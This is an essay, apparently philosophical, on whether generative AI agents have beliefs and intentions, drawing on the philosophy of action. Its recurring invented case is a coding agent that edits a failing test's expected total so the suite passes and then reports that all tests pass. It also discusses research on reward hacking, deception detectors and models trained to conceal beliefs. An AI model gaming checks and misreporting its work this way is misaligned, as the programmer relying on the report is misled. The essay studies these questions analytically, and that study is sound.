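# Do generative AI agents have beliefs, goals and intentions? What the philosophy of action can say about what they do

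## What generative agents are and how philosophers explain action

A generative agent is an AI system in which a language model repeatedly chooses a step and carries it out through tools to complete a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a code editor or a program that sends messages. People who work with these systems explain an agent's behaviour as they would a colleague's. They say that it thought the file was in another folder, that it wanted the tests to pass, or that it meant to ask first and then forgot. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such explanations are true, merely useful, or misleading.

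The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about what it takes for such an explanation to be true of anyone. The second issue belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person's raising her arm once one subtracts the fact that the arm went up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic version of the question. One can likewise ask what remains of a software agent's changing a file once one subtracts the fact that the file changed.

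### How a generative agent works

A generative agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recombines the numbers, so the list for "bank" ends up different in a sentence about money than in one about rivers.

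The temporary values that the layers compute are the model's activations, which depend on the text. The weights are the numbers that govern the recombining. Training fixes them, and they are the same in every run of the model. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process to get the next token.

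Training begins with predicting the next token in an enormous stock of text. For each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. A model trained only in this way will continue almost any text plausibly, including toxic text, and has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

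In his Aeon essay *Frontier AI ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes the stages that usually follow. Developers first train the model further on examples of good responses, then use human feedback. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, a person judges which is better, and a second model learns to predict such judgements. The second model supplies the score for reinforcement learning, which is training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of agents also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. A known weakness of this method is that a program that checks only whether the tests pass gives the same score for weakening a test as for repairing the fault.

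A trained model can do very little by itself. Lazar calls it "stateless" because it has no memory beyond the text it is processing, and it cannot open a file. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that stores its memory, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, uses "harness" instead and defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness.

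At each step of the loop, the scaffold assembles a text that contains the task, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model continues that text. It often begins with written reasoning (also known as a chain of thought) and then produces a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the command, appends the output to the record and calls the model again. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the agent needs these results at every step to assess its progress. The loop ends when the model produces a final message or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. A run is the whole process from the first instruction to the last output.

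The Decoder contrasts this with automation, which executes a plan that somebody fixed in advance. An agent also makes the plan. But the model in this arrangement only produces text, and the scaffold handles all interaction with the outside world. The model's weights normally don't change. Only text carries over from one step to the next, along with some stored computations that the software could redo from the text.

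To illustrate the loop, suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a project in which three of forty tests fail, and tells it to make the test suite pass. (A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected result.) The agent runs the tests and writes a short plan in a notes file to find the faults, repair them and run the tests again. It repairs two functions, and two of the three failing tests pass. The third checks that an invoice comes to 107.10, but the program keeps producing 107.09. After several attempts to fix this, the agent changes the expected total in the test to 107.09, runs the suite again and reports that all tests pass.

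Real agents already take on much longer jobs than this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, a commercial agent that automates web searches, software development and online purchases, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports how OpenAI's agents performed on research tasks. By October 2026 the agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and poor at writing the software that serves models to users (25 per cent). These are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems. TechRadar adds that agents need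 close supervision, because an assignment that looks complete can contain mistakes that people then have to correct. The invented programmer has an assignment like this and does not know that it contains mistakes.

### Two uses of the name

"Generative agent" also has a narrower use, from research on a simulated town. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 characters into Smallville, a game world that resembles The Sims, and used a version of ChatGPT to generate their behaviour. Each character began as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and knows the couple next door.

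The scaffold kept a "memory stream" for each character, a list of dated sentences about what the character had seen and done. Before each decision, it scored every memory for recency, importance and relevance. The recency score shrank by half a per cent for each game hour since the memory's last use. The model rated importance from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out got an 8). Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold put the three scores on a common scale, added them, and gave the model the memories with the highest totals.

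The scaffold added reflection and planning to the memories. When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold prompted the model for general conclusions and stored them as "reflections". One was that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. The scaffold also had the model plan the day in five to eight parts, then divide these into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Planning was necessary because when Park and colleagues only asked the model what Klaus should do at each moment, he had lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

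The best-known result concerns a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe. Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the idea of holding it. Over two simulated days she invited guests and decorated the cafe. Word reached twelve other characters, and five of them turned up at the right time. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicts, including a painter who was busy with a coming show. The other four said in interviews that they were interested, but they made no plan to come, which illustrates the gap between wanting and intending.

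To measure believability, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers from the full system, from versions with parts of the memory removed, and from crowdworkers who had watched a replay of a character's life and answered as that character. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the full system scored 29.89, the crowdworkers 22.95, and the version without any of the memory stream 21.21. Park and colleagues do not present the crowdworkers' answers as the best that people could give. The experiment shows that memory, reflection and planning make people more inclined to see a character as lifelike, but it does not show whether the character wanted anything.

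Lazar uses "generative agent" more widely. He defines it as a generative AI system in which a language model "can call on different resources to realise its goals". It counts as an agent because it can respond to a prompt by deciding whether to use a tool. It doesn't need a town or a biography, and it doesn't have to seem lifelike. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, a slightly updated version of the essay, Lazar (2024) replaced the name with "Language Model Agent" and emphasised sequences of actions that no one supervises. The coding agent is a generative agent in this wider sense. This sense also makes the philosophical question pressing, because the test file really did change and a real programmer would rely on the report.

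All of these writers use the vocabulary of action, then partly retract it. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that their talk of agents doing things is shorthand, and compare the characters to animated Disney figures that "do not imply genuine agency". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* has a similar footnote, which defines "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes. Lazar defines his agents by their goals and decisions, but later writes that they have "no mind, no self" because developers train language models to predict the next token.

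This caution is sensible, but the arguments for it are weak. Park and colleagues have the best case, since they set out to make characters that look alive and then tested whether they did. The Index's contrast between choosing and computing holds only if nothing can be both. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply that a human being is made of cells, each a mindless mechanism, so a mechanical make-up cannot by itself rule out agency. Lazar's inference also has a gap. The training objective explains why the weights have the values they have, but what those weights compute while a model is planning a repair is a separate question that researchers can investigate. These replies show only that describing a generative agent's machinery does not settle whether it has a mind.

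### The standard account of action

We ordinarily explain and predict what people do by what they believe, want and intend. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. List points out that economics, political science, anthropology and history also treat people as agents who pursue goals and make choices.

Most of the mental states in folk psychology are propositional attitudes, meaning that they are directed at a proposition. One person might believe that the tests pass, another might want them to pass, and a third might doubt that they do. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such an attitude. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it, while representationalists require internal states with the right content and causal role.

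People readily attribute mental states to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel as evidence that people see desires and intentions even in the movements of animated objects. So the fact that we readily think an AI agent "wanted the tests to pass" is poor evidence that it wanted anything.

In one tradition in computer science, engineers build an agent's attitudes in by hand. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes such programs, which are modelled on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman and have separate data structures for beliefs (what the agent knows about the world), desires (what it wants) and intentions (what it actually pursues). Anyone can find out what such a program believes, in the engineers' sense, by reading its list of beliefs. Nobody built a list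 like that into a language model. The coding agent's notes file does contain a plan, but whether a sentence in a file amounts to an intention is still an open question.

Whether a system has propositional attitudes is a different question from whether it is conscious. Propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, are states that are about something and help to explain what the system does, while a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, so a belief need not be a conscious episode, although some philosophers think that only a being capable of consciousness could have beliefs.

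The standard account of action goes back to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. In a very broad sense everything acts, since a fire acts on the log it burns. Anscombe and Davidson wanted a narrower sense, and they took intentional action as the basic case. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. She didn't mean to alert the burglar, but it is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally.

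The other half of the account connects intentional action with reasons. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. His desire for a haircut and his belief that Gus will give him one together make sense of the visit. Davidson called such a pair the "primary reason" for an action, and added that the pair must cause the action. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, yet go only for the haircut. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but Davidson argued that the haircut is the real reason because the desire for it, with its matching belief, caused Larry to go.

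Cases like Davidson's own example of a climber raise a problem for the causal claim. The climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, believes that loosening his grip would do it, and is so unnerved by these thoughts that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to loosen his grip and cause it to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally. Defenders of the causal claim therefore say that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and have worked for decades on what that way is. Many of them also hold that an intention comes between the belief and desire and the movement, because a person can want to go to the dentist for months without ever deciding to go. Other philosophers reject the causal claim but keep the rest of the account. Some of them say that an explanation by reasons identifies the goal of an action. Followers of Anscombe say that it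 draws on a special knowledge that people have of what they are doing.

On the standard account, the coding agent changed the expected total because it wanted the suite to pass and believed that the change would make it pass. This explanation has the same form as the one about Larry. Nobody seriously doubts that Larry wants things, but the agent may not want anything. If it has no attitudes at all, the account implies that it did not, strictly, act, and that the file changed as a result of processes in a computer, much as the log burned. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theory may describe only one important kind of agency, and that simpler kinds may need no mental representations. A generative agent could have one of these simpler kinds of agency.

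The invented case raises a number of questions, and the answers need not all go the same way:

- What did the agent believe? Perhaps that the program was now correct, or perhaps only that the suite would pass. It may also have believed that 107.10 was wrong from the start. Tests do contain mistakes, and on that last reading the edit was an honest correction.
- What did it want? The instruction mentioned only the test suite, though almost any colleague would have understood the programmer to want a program that works.
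- What did it intend? The notes file said to find the faults and repair them. Either the agent gave up that plan at the third test, or the file never recorded a commitment in the first place.
- What was it doing when it changed the expected total? It was making the suite pass. If 107.10 was the correct figure, it was also hiding a fault from the programmer, and it could have meant the one without meaning the other.
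- Why did it do that? The agent will supply a reason in fluent prose to anyone who asks, and the model may compose that reason on the spot, with no connection to whatever produced the edit.
- Who or what did it? The weights are one candidate, but a great many other runs share them. Another is this single run. The model and the scaffold together have a claim, since only the scaffold touched the file. So does the character, the helpful assistant in whose voice the model wrote that all tests now pass.

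## What it takes to have beliefs and desires at all

Two people with different views of what belief is could agree about every line the coding agent wrote and still disagree about whether it believed the program was correct when it reported that all tests pass. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace much of the current dispute about these systems to older disagreements of this kind. The most important one here is between interpretationists and representationalists.

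### Belief as a matter of prediction

Daniel Dennett's interpretationism starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of his chapter "True Believers", describes all three. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics, as one might to a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, one ignores what the thing is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. Most people predict their computers this way, and it works well unless something such as extreme cold stops the computer from working as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

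Dennett gives rules for working out what a system believes and wants. It believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. It wants what is good for it and whatever it believes is a means to that. The interpreter starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and assumes less when it falls short. By these rules, the coding agent believes that the program produces 107.09, because it has read the output of the invoice test. It wants the test suite to pass, because it was instructed to make it pass. We would therefore expect it to look at the code that rounds the total, even if we knew nothing about its weights.

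Dennett's central claim is that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Believing a particular thing consists in that belief appearing in the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour. He still thinks belief is objective. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle in a city would not need to think of its inhabitants as wanting anything, but they would miss a real pattern. Dennett thinks one can doubt that each part of this pattern corresponds to something in the brain without doubting the pattern itself.

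An obvious worry is that interpretationism ascribes beliefs and desires too widely, even to a thermostat, which behaves as if it believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, treat this permissiveness as part of the view. They stress that it allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

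Dennett accepts the similarity to the thermostat but thinks the thermostat's "belief" has very little content. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to one, so hardly anything about it concerns temperature in particular. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, it becomes harder to reconnect it to something else without rebuilding it. The coding agent, for example, could not regulate the water level in a tank by making the edits it makes to an invoice program.

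According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), interpretationists like Dennett also require parsimony. They attribute beliefs and desires to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test because a sentence about its design explains everything it does.

We can apply this rule to the agent's edit of the invoice total. Training may have left the model with a habit of changing the expected number whenever a test keeps failing. If that habit is enough to predict everything the agent does around failing tests, an interpretationist has no reason to attribute a desire to it. But suppose the agent responds to a locked test file by adding a line to the program that returns 107.10 for that one invoice. Or suppose somebody mentions a second, hidden set of tests, and the agent goes back to looking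 for the rounding fault. One could add a new habit for each case, but a desire for the tests to pass already accounts for all of them.

Donald Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about language. Someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language has to work out what the words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, because the evidence for both is what the speaker says and does. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs.

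Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini class as a dispositionalist, defined belief and desire as a pair:

- An agent desires P if it tends to do things that would produce P, supposing that its beliefs are true.
- An agent believes P if it tends to do things that would satisfy its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs are true.

Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so very different combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour. Suppose I say that the coding agent wants the tests to fail, and believes that the test program prints "pass" whenever a test fails. Everything it did then makes sense as an attempt to break the code. If you point out that it told the programmer that all tests pass, I can answer that it uses "pass" to mean "fail". This interpretation is absurd, but it fits both the behaviour and the definitions. Interpreters rule it out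 by making a further assumption. Dennett's version is that a system believes what its experience should have taught it. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) cites Davidson's version, that error is possible only against a background of widespread success.

### Belief as an inner state

Representationalists think that belief is something inside the system and that behaviour is evidence of it. Jerry Fodor, quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, said that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must have meaning, in the sense that one can ask whether they are true or fulfilled. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations of common sense must be largely true of them, for example that someone who wants P, and believes that doing A will bring P about, will tend to do A.

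We can see what the conditions add by considering a machine that only looks up each situation in an enormous table and prints the response beside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a language model of this kind and compares it with the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead". An interpretationist who goes strictly by behaviour has to credit the machine with whatever beliefs she would credit to a model that behaved identically. Fodor does not have to, because nothing in the table represents a fact, such as the folder's being empty, and affects the machine's responses wherever that fact matters.

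Smith and colleagues also give an example that supports the opposite view. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. Its opponent would be wise to expect them. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one results from the search. If beliefs can be like that, looking for them one by one inside a system will miss some. Smith and colleagues side with Dennett for practical purposes. They allow that an explicit inner representation may be enough for belief but don't think it is necessary.

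*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common procedure for finding beliefs, desires or intentions inside a network. Researchers take a candidate internal state and check whether it performs the functions characteristic of one of these attitudes. The list of functions comes from what believers ordinarily do and infer, so researchers still depend on behaviour to decide what to look for. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless expect representationalists to have the easier time with language models. Behavioural evidence about the models is thinner than it is for people, but researchers can inspect every activation, which nobody can do with a brain.

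### English sentences as beliefs and desires

For one kind of agent, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nobody needs to search the activations at all. They call the systems "language agents" and take the characters of Smallville as their model. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language agent stores English sentences about what it has observed and what it is after. The scaffold passes them to the language model, which uses them to plan.
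2. These sentences do the work of beliefs and desires. To believe P is to have a sentence stating P in the memory stream, and to desire P is to have a sentence there that says "You desire that P".
3. Most theories of belief and desire ask for nothing beyond states that do this work, or the behaviour that results from them.
4. So on most theories, language agents have beliefs and desires.

Their support for the third premise is a survey of theories, with these results:

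| Theory | What it requires | Verdict on a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker) | Tendencies to act and reason as a believer would | Has both |
| Interpretationism (Dennett, Davidson) | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of beliefs and desires | Has both |
| Wide dispositionalism (Eric Schwitzgebel) | The same tendencies, plus tendencies to have conscious experiences | At best a borderline believer, if it cannot be conscious |
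| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when P seems to be the case | No desires, if it cannot be conscious |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | Inner states with content, causal powers and the familiar generalisations | Has both |
| Functionalism based on common sense (David Lewis) | States that fit the platitudes of folk psychology | Has both |
| Psychofunctionalism | States with the roles that science finds in human cognition | Possibly neither |

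Fodor hypothesized that thinking takes place in an inner language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that language agents satisfy this hypothesis, and that their language of thought is English.

I think most of the difficulty is in the second premise. In its favour, the sentence about the Valentine's Day party did shape Isabella's behaviour, and without that goal it is hard to say what her conversations had in common. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that she invited every resident, which overstates what Park and colleagues found.) But a "plan the party" note on a forgetful host's refrigerator might have the same effects, and nobody would say that the note is the host's desire. The note works because the host is disposed to act on such notes. Similarly, the sentence in Isabella's memory works because the model tends to continue a text as a person with the stated goal would. If there is a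 desire here, it belongs to the sentence, the model and the scaffold together.

This isn't a problem for a dispositionalist, who only cares how the whole system tends to behave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept it too, since they compare the model to a cerebral cortex and ascribe the beliefs and desires to the agent. But it undermines the idea that we can find out what an agent wants by reading its files.

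Labelling a sentence a goal also doesn't guarantee that it functions as one. Suppose a coding agent's instructions include the line "Goal: keep the programmer fully informed", but in run after run the agent hides the faults it can't repair. The line is meaningful and may affect what the model writes, but it doesn't fit the familiar generalisation about wanting, so by Fodor's own third condition it isn't a desire. Meanwhile, the agent may have a strong tendency to make tests pass by any available means. That tendency could have come from training, in which case no file would mention it.

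The premise needs evidence for each agent that the stored sentence governs what the agent does. To test this, one could change the sentence and see whether the behaviour changes, then block the usual route to the goal and see whether the agent finds another. Smallville's characters mostly do what their descriptions say, which makes the premise look safer than it is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "language agent" only for systems built very much like those characters, and a coding agent without a biography or a stream of scored memories is further from their model.

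### One action, many explanations

In the case of the edited test, we can infer what the agent believed from what it did only if we already know what it wanted, and we can infer what it wanted only if we already know what it believed.

Let *s* be the value the agent places on a passing suite, *c* how bad it considers hiding a real fault, and *p* its confidence that 107.10 was a mistake in the test. The agent can edit the test, or it can leave the test failing and say so. If we set the value of the second option at zero, the expected value of editing is *s* − (1 − *p*) × *c*. A rational agent therefore edits whenever *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*.

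An agent that minds hiding a fault ten times as much as it values a passing test suite will edit a test only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the test is wrong. An agent that minds hiding a fault less than it values a passing suite will edit the test whatever it believes. If both agents edit the test, the programmer sees the same change, even though the first agent was correcting what it took to be a mistake and the second would have made the change anyway.

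With a person, we would vary the circumstances. We could show her a tax table that proves 107.10 is right and see whether she still changes the test. If the table convinces her, *p* is close to zero, and changing the test anyway would show that she puts the passing suite first. This method works when we can fix the belief from outside and know that we have done so.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that we often can't tell what a language model believes or wants. They study deception detectors, which are methods for telling when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. Testing a detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest, and to label them we need to know what the system believed and wanted. The researchers describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets us predict the third.

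Ascribing beliefs and goals to an AI agent can be useful. For example, a programmer may decide that Gemini, Google's model, "thinks" the project uses virtualenv when it uses poetry (both are tools for managing Python projects), correct the prompt, and get the result he wanted. These ascriptions become a problem when a lot depends on exactly which belief or goal the agent has.

Biologists can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. We have no comparable list of desires for language models. One candidate is that a model wants to reduce the penalty it received in training, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. It may describe what shaped the creature without describing anything that motivates it. So when we try to explain a model's behaviour, we know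 neither its beliefs nor its desires.

The beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. If we put the tax table into the agent's prompt, the model may come to believe that 107.10 is correct. It may instead treat the table as fiction and play along, or believe the table but have a reason to hide that belief. Smith and colleagues say these cases are hard to tell apart, but the counterfactual test requires us to distinguish them.

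We catch a liar when her actions contradict what she says, as when she swears that a safe is empty and then goes back for the money. It is easy to get a chatbot to say one thing and then the opposite, but if all it does is produce text, there are no other actions to show which statement it believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less worried about this. They argue that a human who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, and that text allows for quite complex behavior. They cite a 2024 study by Mei and others in which models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers after it had played the responder. This is a good reply to the claim that producing text can't be acting, but it doesn't restore the contrast between sincere action and mere talk, which an interpreter needs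 to detect lying.

Agents with tools do better here, as both papers recognise, because we can compare what they say with what they do. The coding agent might tell the programmer that it has repaired every fault when the record shows that it changed the expected total instead. Even so, Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic settings has many possible explanations. They mention models that modify tests to pass them, and think this is probably closer to a reflex than to a strategy. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may have no view about what its owner thinks and may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical.

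Goldstein and Levinstein see instability as a more general threat. If small changes of wording make a model pursue quite different ends, its actions may serve no unified goal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps the model has a single goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and some of its inconsistent statements are lies. The second reply is worrying because, if we may explain any inconsistency as a lie that serves a hidden goal, hardly any behaviour could be evidence against the claim that the model has that goal. The reply needs to yield predictions of its own, for instance about what the model will do when pleasing the user conflicts with finishing the task.

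### Useful fictions and borrowed words

Fictionalists about AI hold that a sentence like "the agent thinks the file is in another folder" is literally false but still a good way to talk. Similarly, a reader can say that Sherlock Holmes suspects the butler without thinking that Holmes exists. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes up this position for systems that already give out health information and write opinion pieces. These systems' outputs may sometimes deserve more trust than human testimony, so a fictionalist has to explain how we can learn facts from a fictional speaker.

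*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) raises two objections to treating an agent's beliefs as fiction or role-play. The first is that companies design many chatbots in ways that lead people to treat them as real minds, so users find it hard to treat them as fictional characters. But users' difficulty in keeping up a pretence doesn't make its content true. The second is that role-play normally has a player. An actor can pretend to be Hamlet because the actor has intentions of his own, so calling the agent's beliefs "role-play" raises the question of who is playing the role. This objection applies only to versions of the view that rely on the comparison with acting, since readers can attribute beliefs to Sherlock Holmes without an actor playing him.

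One might say instead that the talk is loose. Someone who says that it's three o'clock will usually admit, when pressed, that it's 2:58. Cappelen and Dever argue from patterns of retraction that "ChatGPT understands questions" is not loose talk. Programmers don't normally take back "it thought the file was in the other folder", but some of the people who write about agents do, as we saw in the footnotes that call such words shorthand. So linguistic habits won't settle whether the talk is loose.

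I think fictionalists and interpretationists disagree mainly about what predictive success shows. Both can agree that ascribing beliefs and desires to an agent helps us predict what it does. For Dennett, the ascriptions are true if they predict reliably. A fictionalist replies that false stories can be useful too, and that engineers get good results by pretending that surfaces have no friction. But engineers know that the surfaces actually have a little friction. A fictionalist similarly needs to explain what an agent would have to have for the ascriptions to be literally true. Fodor's conditions are one such explanation, and a fictionalist who adopts them will have to accept that the ascriptions are true if researchers find the inner states that Fodor requires.

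Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by proposing that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that he defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, except that he offers the definition as a stipulation. Congdon finds the term convenient for saying, for example, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare. It also lets people discuss what agents do without first agreeing on what belief is. But it doesn't help with the problems about the invoice test, because if the behaviour doesn't settle whether the agent believed that 107.10 was wrong, it doesn't settle whether the agent quasi-believed it either.

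Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike the minds we know that no determinate fact settles how our concepts of belief and desire apply to them. If so, it might be sensible to redesign the concepts. Human beliefs can be somewhat indeterminate too. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who says that he left his keycard at home. He believes it is at home, but there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard, or in his coat. Dennett allows for such cases and adds that we can often say objectively why there is no fact.

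*Three frameworks for AI mentality* proposes one such redesign, in which belief comes in degrees and along several dimensions. This seems to me better than a yes or no, provided that someone specifies the dimensions. They could include how stable a belief is when the wording changes, how many kinds of action it guides, and how readily it changes in response to evidence. The coding agent might respond well to evidence but have beliefs that shift with the wording.

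### Starting from what the systems evidently do

Cappelen and Dever think that nearly everyone in this debate starts in the wrong place. Goldstein and Levinstein, for instance, take existing theories of belief and check whether language models satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever start instead from observations they consider obvious, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when asked for the capital of France and answers it correctly. Similarly, if it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and is told that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it acknowledges and corrects the mistake.

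Cappelen and Dever then add a series of conditionals. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering a question is an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals, and that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that this approach is unusual because most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time.

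Cappelen and Dever claim only that the conditionals are reasonable inferences, so an action is strong evidence of an intention even if some actions lack one. This claim doesn't rest on functionalism or any other theory of what belief is. They point out that we learn about other people's minds in much the same way, without a theory of mind or a look at anyone's neurons. They also give good replies to bad arguments that a machine has no mind. What a machine is made of doesn't show that it lacks a mind, just as being made of linen and cotton doesn't show that a hundred-dollar bill has no value. Making mistakes doesn't show this either, since children make mistakes and have minds.

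My doubt is about the word "answer" in the first conditional. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers in arithmetic, so if that counts as answering, calculators know arithmetic. If answering also requires understanding the question and replying for a reason, a sceptic won't grant that we can simply see ChatGPT doing it. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) treats this as an open question, asking what beliefs and desires, if any, lead a model to reply. Cappelen and Dever would say that we don't demand such proof from people. But we also see desires in Heider and Simmel's moving shapes, and nobody thinks the shapes have them. To explain why ChatGPT is different, one would naturally point to how much more it can do and how well its replies hold up under further questions, which is the kind of evidence an interpretationist was asking for.

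Even if the argument works, it shows only that a system has beliefs, not which ones. Almost anyone would grant that the coding agent told the programmer that all tests pass. But none of Cappelen and Dever's conditionals lets us infer from that report whether the agent believed, in that run, that the program was correct.

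## Whether generative agents have beliefs

The coding agent told the programmer that all tests pass. To find out whether it also believed that the program was correct, we need to distinguish believing something from storing it as information, saying it, and treating it as true for the sake of a task.

A system can store information that it doesn't believe. The project's history may still contain the old test with its total of 107.10, but nobody thinks that the history believes anything about the invoice. Some of the information that a language model computes is also information it doesn't believe. If a prompt says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that the cup is really red, a capable model answers "blue" to a question about Anna and "red" to a question about the cup. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) traces this ability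 to the way the model routes information through a single slot used for both colours. A researcher who found "blue" in that slot would know that the model represents the cup as blue, but not whether it believes that the cup is blue.

What a system says can also differ from what it believes. Smith and colleagues mention models that other researchers trained to believe that the user was of a particular gender and not to reveal this directly. The belief still affected how the models behaved, so we can learn what they believed from their other behavior rather than from their answers when asked about the user's gender.

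Treating a claim as true for some purpose, which philosophers call acceptance, is harder to tell apart from belief. A defence lawyer can build her whole case on her client's innocence without believing the client is innocent. Agents do a lot that resembles acceptance, because their instructions often specify what to assume or who to be.

Smith and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on Gemini. Some came from MASK, an honesty test that gives the model a role, such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro played this role, even adding stage directions about its posture. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini. The other kind of prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was then very hard to persuade otherwise, although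 strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so it probably wasn't just following instructions when it was told that it was Qwen.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt seems to have changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, whereas the MASK prompts may only have given it a role. Their comparison suggests a rough test, which is that an agent should drop what it merely accepts for a task when the task ends, but keep a belief until it meets evidence against it.

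### Othello-GPT

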